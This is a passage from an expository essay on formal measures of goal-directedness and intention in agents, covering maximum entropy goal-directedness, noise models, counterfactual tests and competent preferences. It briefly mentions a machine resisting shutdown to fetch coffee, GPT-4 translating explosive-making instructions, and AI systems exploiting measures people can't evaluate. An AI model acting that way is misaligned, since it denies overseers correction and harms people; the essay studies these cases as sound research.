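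A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β = −ln 2 predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also give a signed variant, in which MEG gets a minus sign if the policy does worse than random choice at the goal, so this mouse scores −0.19. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, relative to an agent's capabilities, in which 0 means random performance and a negative score means worse than random.

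MEG and the probability of being an agent can differ widely for the same mouse. A mouse that goes to the cheese 55 per cent of the time has a MEG of only 0.005, however long we watch it. After 10,000 trials, though, the averaging formula of Orseau and colleagues gives odds of more than a billion billion to one that the mouse is a cheese-seeker rather than a coin-tosser. We would be practically certain that the mouse has a preference for the cheese and that this preference is very weak.

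MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of MEG. The first is that it doesn't change if we multiply the utilities by any nonzero number or add a constant to them. Some older methods lack this property because they put the utilities into the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1, so a perfect cheese-seeker seems more strongly directed at cheese worth 2 than at cheese worth 1. MEG avoids this because it lets β vary. Multiplying by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged, so seeking and avoiding get the same score.

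MEG is also never below zero, the score of a policy that chooses at random. Its upper limit is the sum of log n over all the decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores.

The remaining property is that nothing is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. If the mouse's choices make no difference to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is to toss a coin, which predicts the mouse's choices no better than chance. So MEG is zero whatever policy the mouse follows.

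### Computing the measure

For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues find the best value of β by gradual adjustment. In each round, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Starting from the last decision and working backwards, compute the value of each action, on the assumption that the agent will also choose noisily later on.
2. Turn these values into a Boltzmann policy with the current β.
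3. Subtract the expected utility of this policy from that of the real one.
4. Add a small multiple of the difference to β, and repeat until β settles.

Once β has settled, we compare the final Boltzmann policy's predictions with random guessing. The method works because the difference in step 3 equals the slope of predictive accuracy as β changes, and the curve has a single peak. For the 80 per cent mouse, whose expected utility is 0.6, we might start at β = 0 and add half the difference to β each time. The Boltzmann policy's expected utility is 0 at first, so β rises to 0.3. Its expected utility is then 0.29, so β rises to about 0.45, and the steps shrink as β approaches 0.69. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but MEG still approaches its correct value.

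If nobody knows what goal the system might have, a second algorithm searches for the utility function with the highest MEG. It uses a neural network as the utility function and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. The search can get stuck below the highest MEG, so its result is only a lower bound on that value.

Both experiments took place in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. Three times in ten, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. MEG depends on the agent's choices, so a fall caused by the wind doesn't count as a mistake.

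In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 0.9 in epsilon-greedy policies. As expected, MEG fell as the policies got worse. With the real reward as the goal, it was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upwards. With a goal found by the neural network, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1.

In the other experiment, the agent always acted perfectly, but its task got easier as the goal region grew from one square to four. MEG for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies do well at a task, success is weak evidence that the agent was trying. The search for an unknown goal gave scores between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares, though every goal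 square gave the same reward. With a single goal square, the search gave a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward, so the search can miss the best-fitting goal.

### Which mistakes each model forgives

The two noise models differ most when some mistakes are much worse than others. In both models below, a mouse at a junction with four exits chooses the best exit 62 per cent of the time.

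| Behind the exit | Utility | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.38 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large block of cheese | 10 | 62% | 62% |
| A slightly smaller block | 9 | 12.7% | 37.6% |
| Nothing | 0 | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| A cat | −10 | 12.7% | 0.003% |

An epsilon-greedy mouse visits the cat as often as the smaller block. A Boltzmann mouse often takes the smaller block but meets the cat only about once in 36,000 visits. So if an observer assumes Boltzmann noise, taking the smaller block is weak evidence against the proposed goal, while a single visit to the cat is strong evidence against it. If the observer assumes epsilon-greedy noise, both mistakes count equally against the goal.

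The better assumption depends on what causes the mistakes. Slips from a tremor fit epsilon-greedy noise, while slips from inattention look more like Boltzmann noise because they get rarer as the stakes rise.

In CliffWorld, a perfect policy had a MEG of 37.8 for the real reward. The policy with ε = 0.1 had only 2.4, though it still took the best action about nine times in ten. A likely reason for the large drop is that the agents' epsilon-greedy mistakes don't match the Boltzmann model of mistakes that MEG uses.

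A smaller case shows how this happens. Suppose a mouse meets two sorts of fork equally often and turns the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at both. A wrong turn lowers its utility by 1 at the first sort and by 10 at the second. The best-fitting β is about 0.26, which predicts too many wrong turns at the first sort (43 per cent) and too few at the second (7 per cent). The mouse scores 0.23 nats per fork, but would score 0.37 if every wrong turn lowered its utility by the same amount.

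The search for an unknown goal gave the ε = 0.1 policy a score of 26.1. It found a utility function that fits the agent more than ten times as well as the reward the agent was actually pursuing, perhaps one in which the cliff is less bad. With the wrong noise model, ordinary mistakes can look like evidence of a different goal.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that an observer has unlimited data and assumes the agent's mistakes are Boltzmann noise. They prove that the inferred goal has the same best policies as the agent's real goal as long as the agent takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. Most epsilon-greedy agents meet this condition. But the observer ranks all policies correctly only if the noise really is Boltzmann noise, with some value of β.

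An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise and watched the epsilon-greedy mouse at the junction would correctly conclude that it likes the large block of cheese best. But because the mouse visits the other three exits equally often, the observer would wrongly rank a smaller block of cheese equal to a cat.

Assuming no noise is worse. Skalse and Abate show that a model of perfectly optimal agents is not robust to any misspecification. They also find that, under any of the standard models, an observer may infer the wrong goals if they are wrong about how much the agent discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

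### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Both noise models treat each mistake as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. An observer would expect route A again on the fifth day. The usual Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B, because once the person's goal is known, past choices carry no information about future ones under that model.

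Averaging over ε, as Orseau and colleagues do, helps only a little. After several wrong turns, the observer expects more wrong turns, but doesn't expect the same ones in particular. The device models in their comparison learn what the triangle tends to do in each situation. A system that keeps making the same mistake at the same corner will therefore look more like a device, even if it heads for a balloon the rest of the time.

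Laidlaw and Dragan apply the noise to whole policies instead of single choices. They assume that each person settles on a policy and that better policies are exponentially more likely. Someone who has taken route A four times probably has a policy of taking it, so the model predicts route A. They tested this on people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Their model predicted the players' behaviour far better than ordinary Boltzmann noise, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. But it needs the goal as an input, and it assumes that people are usually close to the best policy.

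Evidence is mixed on how much harm the simpler assumption of standard Boltzmann noise does. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested it on simulated people with known biases, such as myopia (planning too few steps ahead), in randomly generated problems and a driving task. Assuming Boltzmann noise made the inferred goals much less accurate than using the correct model of the bias. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise.

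*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more encouraging. It reports that Boltzmann noise can approximate many known systematic biases if one fits β to the person instead of using a default value. These findings may be compatible, because a low β at least stops the observer from reading too much into each choice. MEG has this protection because it always fits β. But no value of β will make it predict that the mouse always takes the crumb that shuts the gate and makes no other mistakes.

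### What MEG leaves open

MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the tailored functions of the triviality argument by leaving the system's own actions off the list of variables, instead of penalising complicated goals. If the actions are on the list, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they see little point in measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. If the list omits what the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that MEG measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

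The score also depends on the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get completely different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. A record of behaviour is not enough for the method, which also requires running other policies in the same environment. In large environments the computation may not be feasible.

A goal that fits an agent's behaviour well may still not be the goal the agent has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design new environments at will, and if the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

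Rajcic and Søgaard raise more basic objections, using variations on the mouse in the grid. In one, there is no cheese, so all the mouse's strategies are equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

The formula gives the opposite result. The mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so MEG is zero however it behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are *equally* directed at the cheese. That is true, but only because each has zero goal-directedness, the same score as a mouse that chooses its moves by coin toss in a grid with cheese.

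MEG may be too strict in this case, because a mouse that keeps searching where there is never any cheese might still want some. MEG can still be positive if the cheese is only sometimes missing. Suppose the mouse decides by smell, and there is cheese behind the smell half the time. Following the smell then has an expected utility of 0, and walking away has −1. A mouse that follows the smell 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and its trips to an empty corner count in favour of the goal. The score drops to zero only if there is never cheese behind the smell.

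Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that MEG may already handle this case. The stone has only one option, so its highest possible score is log 1, which is zero.

They think a black hole is a harder case. It replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on how we formalise the situation. They are right that the proposition doesn't strictly apply if we draw a causal arrow from the mouse's step to its final position, because it requires that no such path exists. But the proof needs only that all policies have the same expected utility, and they do, so MEG is still zero. If we let the utility depend on the route into the hole, the mouse can affect it, and MEG may be positive. The score again depends on which variables we choose, and it seems right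 to count always falling in from the left as evidence of some preference about routes.

A different problem arises with two mice that can each smell the cheese, see what the other does, and decide in light of the other's decision. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal graph then contains a loop, so the usual calculations no longer work. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but they need assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

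We can avoid the loop by drawing the moves in order of time, provided each mouse reacts only to moves the other has already made. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and compute MEG for the other, but this works only as long as the first mouse doesn't adapt. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bad at following smells or bluffing to mislead its rival. To tell a mistake from a bluff, we need to know how the rival would respond. One mouse's score can also change whenever the other learns something. The proposition about influence doesn't help here, because both mice affect who gets the cheese.

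It also doesn't help with the objection about granularity, which is probably the most serious. The mouse can affect all the candidate goals, from getting this piece of cheese to staving off hunger. If these goals always coincide in the grid, they have the same MEG.

Another theorem of MacDermott and colleagues makes this problem worse. If the mouse can influence its hunger only by getting the cheese, it must score at least as highly for some goal about cheese as for any goal about hunger. They see this as an advantage, because a system that pursues something next week must also appear to pursue what leads to it tomorrow, so we can find evidence of a goal without following the system into the far future. But the theorem also means MEG can't show that the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry.

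Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a model fits a system and aren't an objective property of the system. They accept that the scores may still be useful in suitable settings. In the mouse example, a suitable setting would be one where cheese is available but the mouse isn't hungry, for instance because it has just eaten its fill of something else.

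## Accidental outcomes and tests by changing the situation

MEG and the comparison between agents and devices both score what a system does in the situations it happens to meet. The system also brings about things it isn't aiming at, and the results alone don't show which these are.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a lucky success. An app picks videos to maximise the time its users spend watching, and the viewing time shoots up when one user falls asleep with the app running. The paper also gives an example of a foreseen side effect, in which Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. A standard case of unforeseen harm comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way to his uncle's house he gets so agitated that he loses control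 of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

The app got its viewing time, Bob destroyed a car, and Louis killed the man he wanted dead. But most people would say the app did nothing to get that time, Bob wasn't trying to destroy the car, and Louis didn't mean to run anyone over. To justify these judgements, we have to consider what each agent would have done if the situation had been different.

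### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

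Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the method uses only what a system actually does. They add that the method works poorly for very simple choices. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its behaviour already has a very short description, and describing it in terms of a goal can't be shorter.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse can't see the cheese before it moves, but it can learn from earlier trials. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

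pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. The test is to change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether it changes direction.

| Change | p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
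| Ice usually reverses the mouse's direction | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse with a fixed habit of going right does well until we move the cheese. A mouse that always heads for wherever the cheese usually is copes with that change but not with the reversing ice, where it has to set off left to arrive on the right. Only a mouse that responds to where its steps lead makes the better choice in all four rows.

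The test works only if we change something that holds across trials, so that the mouse can adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish object-level variables, which describe a single trial, from mechanism variables, which describe the rules that hold across trials. The direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables. The slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's own decision rule are mechanisms. Suppose we pick the mouse up mid-trial and put it down on the left. This changes an object-level variable, and the mouse had no way to prepare for it, so we learn nothing from its setting off to the right as usual. If we change how slippery the ice is and leave it that way for hundreds of trials, we change a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt.

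The same method can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. We could give the mouse cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that varies one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

MEG leaves open whether the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry. In principle, we could find out by serving cheese that doesn't relieve hunger and seeing whether the mouse still goes where the cheese is. But we would have to include hunger in the model, because otherwise the algorithm would label the cheese as what the mouse ultimately wants. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that such labels have meaning only relative to a choice of variables.

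The algorithm provably gives the right answer for agents that respond optimally to every change. Real agents don't, but some of their mistakes have little effect on the answer. For example, if a mouse goes right on 80 per cent of trials before we move the cheese and on 20 per cent afterwards, it has plainly changed its rule, despite its mistakes.

Failures to learn are more serious. Suppose the ice now carries the mouse to the left whatever it does. A perfect agent would have no reason to respond when we move the cheese, but a real mouse might still scramble towards it. The algorithm discards any response that persists when the choice has no effect, on the grounds that the agent can't be responding for the sake of the result. It would therefore classify the mouse as a non-agent, though a more natural conclusion is that the mouse wants the cheese and hasn't understood the ice.

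MacDermott and colleagues object that the choice of which variables to call mechanisms is arbitrary. They point out that their own example, in which the mouse can tell where the cheese is, has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, except that none of its variables are labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the labelled version but not in the unlabelled one.

Repeated trials give a partial answer, since we can call whatever stays fixed between trials a mechanism. But a mouse that sees the cheese can respond within a single trial, and a person can respond as soon as someone mentions the ice. We can describe this as either a new policy or the old policy applied to new information. The objection seems right about the algorithm, but it weakens the idea behind the algorithm less, because under both descriptions the mouse's step depends on where the step will lead.

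MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer when a measure of degree would fit better. But they think MEG might generalise better if one measured it under deliberate changes like these.

### Intending an outcome

To deal with Bob and Louis, we need to know which results of a particular action the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the thought that an agent intends to affect something if it would not have bothered to act had the action made no difference to that thing. Write EU for expected utility by the agent's own beliefs, a for the action it took and a′ for an alternative. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O if:

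EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the values it would have under a)

for at least one a′ in a chosen set of alternatives, and if no smaller part of O would be enough. A single outcome is also intended if it belongs to such a set.

Suppose Bob values the insurance payment at 100 and the trouble and risk of starting the fire at -10, and he doesn't care about Alice's car. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him and doing nothing is worth 0, so he burns it. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

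Now suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 20 to him. Burning the garage is then worth 110. Doing nothing is worth 100 if the payment is guaranteed, 20 if the loss of the car is guaranteed, and 120 if both are. Only guaranteeing both would stop him, so he intended both. If the loss of the car were worth only 5 to him, guaranteeing the payment would be enough to stop him (100 against 95), and the loss of the car would be a side effect he enjoyed.

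Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, as when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it and knows that the passengers will die. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave indirect intent out of their definition. An unintended harm can still be the agent's fault, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. Their measure is how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, and it is reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. Doing nothing would have been less trouble for Bob than starting a fire, so he gets the maximum blame for the car.

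The sleeping user is a problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, in which an agent that intends to affect something intends to bring about the best value it considers possible. Suppose a user who likes a video watches for one hour, while a sleeping user leaves the app running for eight. The app picks its videos to affect viewing time, and the best possible value is eight hours. As Ward and colleagues point out, the app would then intend the eight hours, which it can't influence, but not the one hour that it works for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a related problem when chance plays a large part, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. They say it is then more natural to speak of hoping than of intending.

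Ward and colleagues use a similar inequality but fix outcomes only in particular circumstances, and in as few of them as necessary. A sleeping user leaves the app running whatever it shows, so fixing that outcome makes no other choice of video more attractive, and the definition does not count the eight hours as intended. They prove that, under their definition, no agent intentionally causes an outcome that would have come about whatever the agent did. The definition does count necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so the machine that resists being switched off in order to fetch the coffee intends to stay on, just as it intends to get the beans.

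In Louis's case, both definitions rely on what he believed. He didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, so as far as he knew, he had every reason not to run the man over. A test based only on behaviour might give the wrong answer. Louis would have stayed at home if his uncle had been certain to die that day anyway, and an observer who knew only this might conclude that he intended the death he caused in the crash.

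The results also depend on which alternative we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He turns down another that pays the same and would have pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. This seems harmless, because "Why do you work?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions.

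How finely we divide the outcomes matters more. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley into one man, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends to kill him if the model has only a variable for his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend the second model for someone who can't imagine the man surviving, but following this advice again requires knowing what the agent thinks.

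### Systems that no longer learn

We rarely know the beliefs or utilities of an AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed by some other means. They prove that this agrees with their belief-based definition if the system responds optimally to every change and abandons its old policy whenever another would do equally well.

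Imperfect agents can break both conditions. Suppose a mouse has always gone right to get cheese, and we now put cheese at both ends. The mouse no longer has a reason to prefer either direction. If it keeps going right out of habit, we would wrongly conclude that it never intended to get the cheese. We could avoid this error by making the old route slightly harder, for instance by adding a step to climb. An agent that changes its behaviour for no reason causes the opposite error, because it seems to intend whatever the experimenter has just guaranteed.

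Ward and colleagues apply the definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the end of the level, on the far right. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on that version and then put the coin in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with the coin in many different places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

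Neither agent was still learning during these tests. Kenton and colleagues consider a similar case, in which someone has replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It isn't an agent under their definition because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which usually stay fixed after training but would have ended up with a different policy if trained in a different world.

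When the coin is moved, the first CoinRun agent runs past it. If we allow retraining with the coin in its new position, we get an agent that goes to the coin, so the training process responds to the coin's position even though the finished agent doesn't. Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often means including the process that created the system, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. That makes sense if we want to explain why a system has its habits. To predict what a finished system will do, we should leave retraining out unless someone is going to retrain it.

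### Tests on language models

A language model can respond to a change without retraining, because it reads about the change in its prompt. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for their behavioural definition to apply approximately.

In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Its first answer was apparently meant to get the user to seek help, since it changed its answer once that outcome was guaranteed.

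In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". The apple case was a control, showing that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit.

In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but, strangely, refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight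 to avoiding harm.

The added sentence guaranteed an outcome and also named the explosive. A control like the apple would help here too, such as a prompt that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused that prompt, we couldn't use its refusal to judge whether teaching someone had been its goal. Repeating each prompt would also help, because the published examples show only one reply to each, and a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

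*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to build benchmarks that test whether models consistently intend helpful and harmless outcomes and the steps that lead to them, and concludes that they can.

More recent work, by people interested in legal responsibility, mostly rates how purposeful a system's conduct looks overall. *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts have always inferred intent from conduct, and sometimes simply imputed it, to assign blame and manage risk. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports expert ratings of Anthropic's models on qualities such as autonomy and persistence. The average score rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

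*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a more explicit version of this approach, the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators give a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Some of the proposed tasks change the situation, for example by interrupting a system to see whether it returns to its plan. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet scored any real system. Their one worked example is an imaginary assistant for drafting contracts, which they place at about 3.0, and they suggest requiring a lawyer's approval for its key clauses.

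Because the score is an average, a system with full marks for everything except foresight, where it got 0, would score 3.2 and reach level 3, although it anticipated none of the consequences of its actions. A high score also wouldn't show which consequences a system intended. Suppose the drafting assistant adds a clause that leaves the other party liable for any losses. We could test whether that was its aim by telling it that a separate agreement already makes the other party liable and seeing whether it still adds the clause. We would also need a control prompt that mentions liability without settling who bears it.

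## Competence-based accounts of goals

Suppose the assistant that drafts contracts keeps producing clauses that no court would enforce. It may know too little law, or it may know enough and not bother to check its work. Its employer would want to know which, because teaching it more law helps only if ignorance is the problem. MEG allows for any level of skill, but it gives a system a low score for poor choices whatever the reason.

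Several accounts try to separate what an agent wants from how well it does, and "competence" means something different in each. Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* calls a *preference* competent when attributing it to an agent is very useful for predicting the agent's behaviour. Adam Shimi's *Focus* (2020) uses the word for success in reaching a goal, and argues that an agent can have a goal even if it has very little competence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, estimates what a model is able to do and calculates how much of that ability it uses.

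### Competent preferences

Steiner discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. In one example, dolphin trainers who wanted a clean pool gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up, so that each piece earned another fish. We can call this a failure only because we know the trainers wanted a clean pool, and we know that because assuming it helps us predict what they do.

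Steiner doubts that people have one true set of values to discover. On this view, preferences belong to the simplified models we use to understand people. They resemble the ideal gas law, which is useful for predicting some systems within limits but is not meant to be fundamental. We can also say that somebody prefers two bananas to one without explaining the rest of their behaviour.

One way to measure the competence of a model that attributes a preference is:

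competence = bits of prediction gained − bits needed to describe the model

A model gains one bit when it makes what happened twice as probable as guessing did. Suppose someone chooses between one banana and two on 1,000 occasions, and the model "prefers two" is right 95 per cent of the time. A guesser would give each option a probability of one half, so the average gain per choice is:

1 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.714 bits

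Over 1,000 choices, the model gains about 714 bits. If it takes 50 bits to describe, its competence is 664 bits. If the model is right only 55 per cent of the time, it gains about 7 bits, so its competence is −43 bits and we would do better without it. It breaks even at an accuracy of about 63 per cent. For simple choices like these, the gain compares the model with random guessing, as MEG does, but in bits instead of nats.

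The total depends on how long we watch. A preference that is right 55 per cent of the time needs about 7,000 choices to save as many bits as its description takes. After 100,000 choices its competence is about 673 bits, more than the strong preference had after 1,000. Steiner refers to "some timescale" but doesn't say which. We could divide by the number of choices, but Steiner's informal description also requires a competent preference to make reliable predictions *across many contexts*, and a long record of one kind of choice wouldn't show that.

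Suppose the figure of 55 per cent combines answers to two questions, each asked half the time. The person says yes to "Would you like two?" on 95 per cent of occasions and to "Is one enough?" on 85 per cent. The model "prefers two bananas" still gains only 7 bits, whereas "says yes to whatever we ask" is right 90 per cent of the time and gains about 531. This person has a habit of agreeing and hardly any preference about bananas. If they told us they preferred two, Steiner would still count the preference as incompetent.

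A model such as "says yes" can be good without containing any preferences. Steiner therefore considers only models that describe a person as an agent, and also wants them to include human limitations. A model that treated every physically possible action as available would lead to the absurd conclusion that we all prefer cancer, because none of us takes the physically possible actions that would lead to a cure. Steiner relies on common sense to decide which actions count as available, and uses the word "magic" for steps like this, which ought to be possible although nobody knows how to carry them out. The account therefore needs a distinction between what a person can't do and what they won't do, but doesn't supply one.

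Competent preferences can conflict. A wish for bacon and a wish to stay slim may both predict what someone does, even though satisfying one frustrates the other. An AI system therefore couldn't avoid doing harm just by checking its plans against people's competent preferences, since every possible future violates some of them. But sometimes the evidence overwhelmingly supports one preference over its opposite. We predict the dolphin trainers' behaviour far better by supposing that they want a clean pool than that they want one full of small pieces of rubbish. Steiner calls such preferences one-sided, and thinks that the easy examples of Goodhart's law are easy because they violate a one-sided preference.

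In the harder examples, an AI system has an incentive to produce results that people can't evaluate. Nobody has a competent preference against those results, yet something still seems to have gone wrong. Steiner hopes to handle these cases with preferences about how we should infer and weigh preferences. For example, we already treat some of our own behaviour as addiction or bias and don't count it as what we really want.

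A reader of Steiner's post asked what it could mean to violate a competent preference. Steiner considered a sharper version of this worry, in which an AI system gives someone one banana whenever they want two. The description "prefers two, except when the AI gives them one" then seems to predict what they get more accurately than "prefers two". If we always chose the more accurate description, no one could violate a competent preference. This would be the triviality argument again, with the exceptions tailored to the outcome.

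Steiner replies that competence depends on how well the preference predicts what people *do*, not on how often they get what they want. Somebody who has never had more than one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference explains how they have reacted so far. They may complain, ask for another, or offer to swap an apple for one. The reply works as long as the person can react. If they have learned that complaining is useless, there will be much less evidence of the preference in their behaviour, as with the mouse that has stopped jumping at the ledge.

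A competent preference needn't be an important one. People can be consistent about bananas and confused about things they care about deeply, such as what they owe their parents. Steiner accepts this, because the definition measures how useful a preference is for predicting what someone does, regardless of how that person feels about it. But Steiner also thinks a preference can only be so important if it barely helps predict anything its owner does. That seems hasty for preferences about rare events. Someone's wishes about how they die may matter enormously to them yet affect almost none of their choices until the end.

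### Focus

Shimi proposes to measure a system's "focus", or how much it is trying to accomplish a goal. The proposal responds to a common misreading of the intentional stance, that if a system has a goal, we can predict that it will *reach* the goal. On this reading, AlphaGo is trying to win at Go because it usually wins. But AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, and it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped trying.

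The 2020 version compares a system with others that we know aim at the goal because someone trained them to. We define a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, and collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, given some minimum amount of training. Then we measure the distance from the system's policy to this collection. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of situations in which two policies choose different actions. A smaller distance means greater focus. A mediocre Go program can have a lot of focus, since the collection includes mediocre policies as well as excellent ones.

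Readers found several problems with this. Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who wants sweet things, tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. Shimi had suggested that training should visit every situation at least once. Policies trained that way would avoid the bitter fruit, so the person's reasonable experiment would count against their having the goal. Shimi agreed that this limits the use of focus, but noted that a person who rarely made such experiments would still score well. Shah also warned against allowing *every* possible learning algorithm, because for any policy, some algorithm ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Every policy would then have maximal focus on every goal.

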